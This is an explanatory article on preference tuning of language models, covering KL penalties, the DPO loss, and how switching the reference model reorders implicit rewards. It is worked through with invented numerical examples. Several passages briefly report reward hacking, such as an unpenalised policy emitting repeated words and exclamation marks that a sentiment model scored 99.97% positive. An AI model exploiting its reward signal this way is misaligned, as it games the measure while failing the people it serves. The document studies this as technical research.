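# How the choice of reference model shapes what preference-tuned systems count as better

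## Preference tuning, reference models and the meanings of "better"

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of language models. People, or models used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the marked ones more likely. The technique became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers have used some form of it in most chat assistants since.

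Nearly all preference-tuning methods use a second language model, called the reference model, which stays fixed during training. The training procedure measures how much more or less probable an answer is under the model being tuned than under the reference. The measured change therefore depends on the choice of reference, much as a measured rise in prices depends on the base year.

Researchers can test how much the choice of reference model matters in two ways. In re-scoring, they recompute the tuned model's scores against another reference, which leaves the model and its answers unchanged. In retraining, they repeat preference tuning with another reference, which produces a different model whose answers may differ.

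### From base model to preference-tuned model

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$.

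Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it continues a prompt and has no particular tendency to answer it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, replied with two sentences giving Bush's name and dates in office.

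Three stages of training separate these models: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning, and a small round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. In SFT, developers train the base model on example answers, and the resulting SFT model responds to questions in the expected format. SFT only provides examples to imitate, so it can't mark one acceptable answer as better than another. Preference tuning does this with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winning") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "losing"). Both answers may give the same advice, one bluntly and the other warmly.

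The recipe has grown. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and 33,000 prompts for comparisons, while Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million of each. By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Such a pipeline may contain several plausible reference models.

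### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

The older way of using preference pairs begins by training a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

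The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ for the prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a reward of 2 has no meaning until someone sets a zero point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

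### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers can apply reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

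Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the best attainable policy closer to the reference. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

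One can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. A divergence of 6 nats means that a typical sampled answer is about $e^6$, or 400, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Identical models have a divergence of zero.

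The measure is asymmetric because it averages over the policy's own answers. It becomes very large when the policy often produces text to which the reference assigns almost no probability, but stays modest when the policy stops producing some answers that the reference would have given. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the penalty applies to each token as the policy generates it, while the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

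The penalty is older than chat assistants. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took a trained sequence model as a prior and trained a second model to earn reward while staying close to the first. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using the language model from which training began as the reference. They wanted the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. When they removed the penalty and rewarded only positive sentiment, the policy produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks, which the sentiment model rated 99.97% positive. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty but used the SFT model as the reference.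 Lambert reports that most implementations still include such a penalty in 2026. The main reason is still that a policy trained only to maximise reward can exploit the reward model's errors.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They solved the penalised objective for its best policy, turned the solution around so that it expressed the reward through the policy, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly on preference pairs:

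$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The symbols $\sigma$, $\beta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are defined as before. The implicit reward $\hat r(x, y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of an answer to the reference model's. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the preferred answer increases relative to that of the rejected one.

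A small rearrangement makes the role of the reference plainer. The quantity inside $\sigma$ equals

$$\beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket is the reference margin, the only number DPO uses from the reference model for a given pair. Programmers can therefore run the reference model over the dataset once, store its log-probabilities and remove it from memory, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use.

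DPO is still in use, though newer methods exist. In *Lecture 6*, from a course based on the textbook, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models that used DPO or a variant. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model, though probably not the best one.

### Starting point and reference are separate choices

In these methods, one model usually supplies both the initial weights for training and the probabilities against which training measures change. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model for both whenever they have it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement as the practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues also used their SFT model to generate the initial summaries for labellers to compare, to initialise the reward model and to provide a baseline in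 the evaluation.

There are decent reasons for the overlap. If the reward model has seen mostly answers like the SFT model's, its scores are most trustworthy when the policy stays close to that model. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the answers in preference datasets come from an SFT model, which makes that model the natural reference. When it is unavailable, they train a substitute on the preferred answers alone to reduce the mismatch with the original.

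Mathematically, the model that training starts from need not be the reference model. The starting model does not appear in the penalised objective or the DPO loss, but it influences the final policy because training stops after a limited number of steps. The reference enters the loss at every step and helps determine which policies have a low loss. An ideal optimiser of the penalised objective would reach the same policy from any starting point, but changing the reference would generally change that policy.

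When DPO training starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, every probability ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, on every pair. A policy that starts from some other model has non-zero implicit rewards before it has trained on any preference data.

Experimenters can easily change the starting model and the reference model together without intending to. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) includes runs that apply DPO after SFT and runs that apply DPO directly to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The configuration files don't specify a reference model, so the training software uses a frozen copy of the starting model. The runs after SFT therefore use the SFT model as both starting point and reference, and the direct runs use the base model as both. Any difference in outcome could come from the starting point, the reference or both. Isolating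 the effect of the reference would require starting both runs from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in its training) and changing only the reference probabilities.

Lambert says the reference model is most often the SFT model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises the more basic worry that DPO is meant to improve on the SFT model, so a penalty for moving away from it may limit the improvement. This worry seems reasonable, but the size of the limit depends on $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, and a weaker penalty also gives less protection against a faulty reward signal.

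### Four meanings of "better"

When researchers write that tuning made a model better, or that one answer is better than another, they may be referring to any of four measurements.

One meaning of "better" is a higher score from a separate reward model. This score takes little compute, but it can be badly wrong, as it was for the gibberish that scored 99.97% positive.

Another measure of "better" is the implicit reward, which requires only the policy and the reference model. Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward.

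Another measure of "better" is plain probability under the policy, or how likely the model is to write an answer. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward and probability can move in opposite directions, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Lambert illustrates this with a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap in implicit reward widened although the probability of the preferred answers could still drift down. The loss still falls as long as the rejected answers lose probability faster.

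The last meaning of "better" is a win in an outside comparison. A human or a model acting as judge compares an answer from the tuned model with one from another model, which need not be the reference, and picks a winner. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers side by side, works this way. Stiennon and colleagues compared model outputs with human-written summaries instead. (They call these "reference summaries", which are unrelated to reference models.) Labellers preferred the output of their tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Length accounted for part of this advantage, and controlling for it lowered the tuned models' figures by about five points.

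An outside comparison is often the most trustworthy of the four, but its result depends on the judge and the opponent. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments on summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline 97% of the time and to human-written ones 96% of the time. Yet a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the post beat the tuned model by 55% to 45%. The supervised baseline also scored higher than the tuned model on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The tuned model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and the team suspected that labellers favoured copying because it is quick to check. Models have since replaced people as judges in many tests, and Lambert notes that GPT-4 and similar models tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

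The four measurements can disagree, as in this invented example. The prompt is "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" The short answer is "No." The long answer is "No. The Wall is very long, but at thirty metres wide it is far too narrow to see from there." A labeller marked the long answer as preferred, overlooking that the width is several times too large. The logarithms are natural, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

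| | Short answer | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference (the SFT model) | −2 | −45 | |
| Log-probability under the tuned policy | −6 | −40 | short |
| Implicit reward | −0.4 | +0.5 | long |
| Score from a separate reward model | 0.6 | 1.8 | long |
| Outside judge who checks the facts | win | loss | short |

Tuning made the short answer about 55 times less probable and the long one about 150 times more probable, so the long answer's implicit reward is higher by 0.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that means a 71% chance that a judge prefers the long answer. The policy is still far more likely to write the short answer, "No.", which it does about once in 400 attempts. It almost never produces the exact wording of the long answer, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

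Suppose we re-score the same policy with the base model as the reference, and the base model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −9 and −38. The implicit rewards become +0.3 for the short answer and −0.2 for the long one. The short answer is now better by implicit reward, so a pair that counted as correct in the reward accuracy now counts as an error. The policy's probabilities, the reward model's scores and the judge's verdict do not change.

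## What a change of reference does to the optimum and the implicit reward

Re-scoring the Great Wall answers against the base model reversed their order, although the policy had not changed. To interpret such a reversal, we need to know what the implicit reward estimates, which follows from the exact solution of the penalised objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

Rafailov and colleagues, drawing on earlier work in reinforcement learning, give the solution for a single prompt $x$:

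$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by the total over all answers so that the probabilities sum to one. This total, the partition function $Z(x)$, depends on the prompt, the reference, the reward and $\beta$, but not on the policy in training.

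The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, and the reference terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi_r$ is the unique maximizer. The identity also shows that any other policy falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_r$, a result that *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states as a lemma. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy 2 nats away falls short by 0.2.

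The role of the reference is easiest to see in the odds between two answers, where $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In the optimum, the odds between two answers are their odds under the reference multiplied by a factor that grows with the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the odds are the same as under the reference. A smaller $\beta$ increases the factor favoring the higher-reward answer, so the optimum concentrates on high-reward answers and the reference matters less, except among answers that tie for the highest reward.

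Only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so multiplying the reward by a number $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies, because one spreads its scores more widely. The formula also covers repeated updates to the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, $k$ rounds that each use the previous round's optimum as the reference give the same result as one round at $\beta/k$.

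### From a policy back to its reward

DPO uses the same relation in reverse, to read a reward off a policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second requires a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

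This determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy. They also prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided that the reference gives every answer a positive probability. There is only one because, if two had this form and differed by $f(x)$, one policy would equal the other multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both policies sum to one over all answers, so this factor must be one and $f(x)$ must be zero.

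Implicit rewards are therefore comparable between answers to the same prompt. Between prompts, the comparison includes an unknown difference in $\beta \log Z$, so an implicit reward of 2 on a cookery question and 1 on a legal question doesn't show that the cookery answer is better. Statistics pooled over prompts have the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues use a linear measure of how strongly a reward depends on features such as length, and they note that a shift for each prompt changes this measure without changing the optimal policy. They also provide a version that such shifts don't affect.

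Another reason for caution is that one can apply the inversion to any policy, trained or untrained. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, every policy that gives answers only where the reference has some probability is optimal for its own implicit reward. This optimality is therefore no evidence of the policy's quality. The claim that the implicit reward reflects human preferences requires evidence that training fitted the preference data well with this particular reference in the loss. The implicit reward changes even during DPO-style training, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) warns that the identity does not mean that training maximises a fixed reward.

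### The swap rule

Let $A$ and $B$ be two reference models that give every answer a positive probability, and write $\hat r_A$ and $\hat r_B$ for the implicit rewards of one policy $\pi$ against each. Adding and subtracting $\beta \log A$ gives

$$\hat r_B(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{B(y \mid x)} = \hat r_A(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{A(y \mid x)}{B(y \mid x)}$$

Replacing reference $A$ with reference $B$ adds $\beta \log(A/B)$ to the implicit reward. This raises the reward for answers that are more probable under $A$ than under $B$ and lowers it for those that are less probable.

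The rule has a counterpart for training. Training against $A$ with reward $r$ has the same optimum as training against $B$ with reward $r + \beta \log(A/B)$. To check this, put the second reward into the formula for the optimum:

$$B \cdot \exp\!\Big(\frac{r + \beta \log (A/B)}{\beta}\Big) = B \cdot \frac{A}{B} \cdot \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big) = A \cdot \exp\!\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big)$$

The two sides agree for every answer, so they also have the same total and the same normalised probabilities.

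If the two references differ, the added term cannot depend on the prompt alone. Both models' probabilities sum to one, so if $A/B$ were the same for all answers to a prompt, it would have to equal one. Any change of reference therefore changes the predicted preference for at least one pair of answers.

*RLVF* (2024) derives a special case with two policies, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, in which the reward is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, the reference is $\pi^-$, and training at $\beta = 1$ recovers $\pi^+$ exactly. The swap rule gives the same result, because training against $\pi^+$ with no reward would leave $\pi^+$ unchanged, and the log-ratio reward compensates for replacing $\pi^+$ with $\pi^-$ as the reference. With the same reward and a lower $\beta$, the optimum exaggerates the differences between $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$.

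The rule also limits what anyone can infer from behaviour, because reference $A$ with reward $r$ produces the same policy as reference $B$ with the adjusted reward. This is a problem for researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their method twice on the same demonstrations in simulated movement tasks, once with a uniform reference, which makes all actions equally likely, and once with a Gaussian distribution from a network frozen before training. The uniform reference did better on the Swimmer task (an average score of 285 against 208), while the Gaussian one did better on Hopper (3,868 against 3,414). They conclude that demonstrations do not separate an unknown reference from the reward without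 further assumptions.

### Retraining and re-scoring in a three-answer example

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two experiments. A user asks a factual question, and the model has three possible responses: it can chat without answering, give the correct answer, or refuse. The reward is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) for the correct answer and 0 for the other two responses. With $\beta = 1$, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is 2 for the correct answer and 1 for the others. The base model mostly chats, while the SFT model has learned to refuse often.

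| | Chatty | Correct | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SFT model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Optimum with the base model as reference | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Optimum with the SFT model as reference | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The fourth row comes from doubling the base model's 0.30 to 0.60, which brings the total to 1.3, and dividing all three numbers by 1.3. The last row comes from the SFT model in the same way, and the total happens to be 1.3 again.

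The bottom two rows show the result of ideal retraining. Both policies give the correct answer 46% of the time, earn the same expected reward of 0.32 and lie 0.06 nats from their own reference, so a test that only counted correct answers would not distinguish them. But they fail differently. The policy trained against the base model chats six times as often as it refuses, while the one trained against the SFT model refuses two and a half times as often as it chats. Chatting and refusing earn the same reward, so each policy keeps its reference's odds between the two.

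The recovered reward is the same in both cases. Each policy's log-ratio to its own reference is −0.26 for the chatty answer, 0.43 for the correct one and −0.26 for the refusal. Adding $\log 1.3$, or 0.26, restores the original rewards of 0, 0.69 and 0. With other numbers, the two normalizing totals would usually differ, and the implicit rewards would agree only up to a constant for the prompt. DPO would reach this result from either reference given unlimited labels that followed the Bradley-Terry formula, pairs covering all three answers, and a model able to represent any distribution over them. The labels would favour the correct answer over each of the others two times in three, which under Bradley-Terry implies a reward gap of exactly $\log 2$.

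Now keep the policy trained against the SFT model and re-score it:

| Reference used for scoring | Chatty | Correct | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −0.26 | 0.43 | −0.26 |
| Base model | −1.36 | 0.43 | 1.35 |

When the base model is the reference, the refusal gets the highest implicit reward, even though no labeller ever preferred it. The SFT stage raised refusals from 10% to 50% and preference tuning then brought them down to 38%, so a comparison with the base model shows only the net rise from 10% to 38%. With the SFT model as reference, the implicit reward gives a 67% chance that a judge prefers the correct answer to the refusal, which matches the labels, but this drops to 29% when the base model is the reference.

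With perfect data and optimisation, retraining with another reference changes the policy but recovers the same reward. Re-scoring changes the reward while leaving the policy as it was, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether the base model would have made a better training reference. In the example, a developer who re-scored against the base model might conclude that using it as the reference leads to a preference for refusals, but training against it yields a policy that refuses only 8% of the time.

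The re-scored numbers are exactly the reward, up to a constant, that would produce this same policy with the base model as reference. This reward is higher for refusals because the base model seldom refuses and the policy often does.

### When two answers change places

With $A$ as the reference, answer $y_1$ has a higher implicit reward than $y_2$ exactly when the policy's odds of $y_1$ to $y_2$ exceed the odds under $A$. Replacing $A$ with $B$ therefore reverses the order when the policy's odds lie between those under $A$ and those under $B$.

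In the three-answer example, the odds of a refusal relative to a correct answer are 1.67 under the SFT model, 0.83 under the policy and 0.33 under the base model. The policy's odds lie between those of the two reference models, so switching the reference reverses which answer has the higher implicit reward. The same is true of the Great Wall answers, where the log-probability of the short answer minus that of the long one is 43 under the SFT model, 34 under the policy and 29 under the base model.

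For a fixed policy, $\beta$ plays no part in this, since it multiplies all implicit rewards by the same positive number. But policies trained with different values of $\beta$ are different policies, and some are more exposed to reversals than others. Suppose that a policy is optimal for reward $r$ against $A$, and that $y_1$ has the higher reward. Re-scoring against $B$ puts $y_2$ ahead when

$$\beta\Big[\log \frac{A(y_2 \mid x)}{B(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{A(y_1 \mid x)}{B(y_1 \mid x)}\Big] > r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

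For the refusal and the correct answer, the bracket is $\ln 5$ and the reward gap is $\ln 2$, so the reversal occurs only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.43. An optimal policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the correct answer 99.8% of the time, and that answer would still rank first with the base model as the reference.

A small $\beta$ offers less protection against a change of reference with real answers, which run to hundreds of tokens. The log-ratio between two references is a sum over tokens, so it can easily reach tens of nats. In the Great Wall example the bracket is 14, so even at $\beta = 0.1$ the swap shifts the comparison by 1.4, which is enough to reverse a gap of 0.9.

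### Separating the SFT part from the preference part

When the SFT model is $A$ and the base model is $B$, the swap rule splits the implicit reward against the base model in two:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)} = \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}}_{\text{change during SFT}} + \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}}_{\text{change during preference tuning}}$$

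For the refusal in the example, 1.35 is the sum of 1.61 from SFT and −0.26 from preference tuning. For the correct answer, SFT contributes nothing and preference tuning contributes 0.43. A pipeline with more stages has one term for each stage, and computing these terms requires saved checkpoints.

Whether the SFT part belongs in a measure of quality depends on what we want to know. SFT never compares two answers, so an answer's probability may rise during that stage only because its style was common in the examples. But somebody usually selected those examples because they were good, and a log-ratio to the base model would reflect that selection too. The log-ratio is a reasonable measure of everything that training after the base model has encouraged, but a poor measure of what the preference labels encouraged unless the SFT part is the same for both answers.

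The split also holds for each token, but the score of a single token needs careful reading. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for an optimal policy

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the next token, $s_t$ is the text so far, and $V(s_t)$ is the value of the best attainable continuation, counting both reward and penalty. A token can thus score well without earning any reward itself, because it leads towards good continuations. Over a whole answer the $V$ terms cancel in sequence, which leaves the total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. That last quantity is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the familiar prompt constant.

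The intermediate values cancel only if the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. This holds for plain text generation but often fails for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps, because a web search or another tool may return different results each time. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which considers log-ratios to pre-trained or SFT checkpoints in this setting, shows that the intermediate values then no longer cancel and that the policy's probabilities alone do not yield the exact reward. Swapping references still adds $\beta \log(A/B)$ to the score, but the score was already only an approximation.

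### A uniform reference

Some methods have no reference model. Their relation to the others becomes clear if one expands the KL divergence and moves the reference term next to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. If the reference is uniform, each of $N$ possible answers has probability $1/N$, and the term $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the constant $-\beta \log N$. This leaves the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*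 proves that preference training without a reference is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The equation splits a KL penalty into an entropy bonus and an extra reward for answers that the reference makes probable. Removing the reference removes that extra reward and leaves the entropy bonus, which encourages variety. In the three-answer example, the optimum with a uniform reference is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, so the model chats and refuses equally often.

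Scoring against a uniform reference ranks answers by their probability under the policy, so reward accuracy equals ranking accuracy. Scored this way, the policy trained against the SFT model gives −0.77 for the chatty answer, 0.33 for the correct one and 0.14 for the refusal. The correct answer again ranks first, but the refusal scores far above the chatty answer even though their rewards are equal. This is because the policy retains the SFT model's bias toward refusals, and the uniform reference does not subtract it.

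A "uniform" reference can be uniform over each token or over whole answers, and the two differ when answers vary in length. A model that picks every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives an answer of $n$ tokens a probability of $100{,}000^{-n}$. Scoring against it at $\beta = 0.1$ adds about 1.15 per token to an answer's implicit reward, which strongly favours long answers. A uniform distribution over whole answers adds the same amount to every answer. *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable, which is equivalent to a uniform distribution over whole answers for comparisons within a prompt.

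### Answers that the reference almost never gives

The theory requires a reference that gives every answer a positive probability. If the reference gives some answer a probability of exactly zero, the optimum does too, whatever finite reward the answer has, and its implicit reward is undefined. Language models meet the requirement on paper, because the function that turns their outputs into probabilities never returns exactly zero. (Sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens do produce zeros.)

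A reference probability can cause trouble when it is very small, even if it isn't zero. Suppose the reference gives a mediocre answer a log-probability of −20 and a better one −60. The optimum gives both the same probability only if the better answer's reward is higher by $40\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gap must be 4, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the better answer 98% of the time, and preference labels can plausibly establish that. At $\beta = 1$ the gap must be 40, which corresponds to a judge who errs about once in $10^{17}$ comparisons. No dataset could confirm a gap that large, so in practice the better answer remains much less likely than the mediocre one.

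Re-scoring has the opposite problem, because dividing by a tiny probability gives an enormous implicit reward. If the base model in the example refused once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in ten, the refusal would score 8.3 against it, which would outweigh any plausible preference for correct answers. The ranking would mostly reflect what the base model is unlikely to write. Base models may well give very low probabilities to a chat assistant's set phrases and formatting, so this is a realistic worry about using them to score tuned policies.

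Retraining may also fail to recover the same reward when some answers are rare, because those answers may not appear in the training data. Zhang samples answers from a recent checkpoint, then trains a policy by fitting the equation between log-ratio and reward on those answers, with that checkpoint as the reference. The proof that this finds the optimum assumes that the data cover every possible answer and that the model can represent the optimal policy. If the model can't, methods with the same ideal solution can produce different policies. Directly maximising the objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, an average over the policy's own answers, while fitting the equation minimises a squared error averaged over the reference's answers. DPO's result similarly depends on which answers appear in its preference pairs. In practice, changing the reference can therefore alter the recovered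 reward as well as the policy, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

### The reference as a prior

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and normalises the result to get a posterior probability. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) propose treating the reference as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, a standard technique that searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines for sequences of an agent's states. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes $\beta$ in the same terms, with a strong penalty corresponding to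 a modest update of the prior.

This reading explains both experiments well. In the three-answer example, the evidence favours the correct answer by two to one over each alternative. Retraining is like giving this evidence to two people with different priors, who will reach different posteriors without either making a mistake. Re-scoring is like dividing one person's posterior by the other person's prior. The quotient contains both the evidence and the disagreement between the priors, and the disagreement can be larger than the evidence.

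Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to argue that the reference does more than restrain training. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search for good answers were flawless, so better reward models would not prevent it. The reference, as the prior, preserves a variety of fluent answers. The paper also distinguishes between describing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. An unsuitable reference is a failure of the first kind, so a better optimiser would only bring the policy closer to the wrong target.

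The Bayesian view does not determine which model should be the prior. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the original pretrained model, while most preference tuning uses the SFT model. SFT could be regarded as an earlier update on other evidence, which would make the SFT model the natural prior for the preference data and would match the split into two log-ratios above. This is an analogy at best, because SFT stops after a limited number of steps and follows no exact Bayesian rule.

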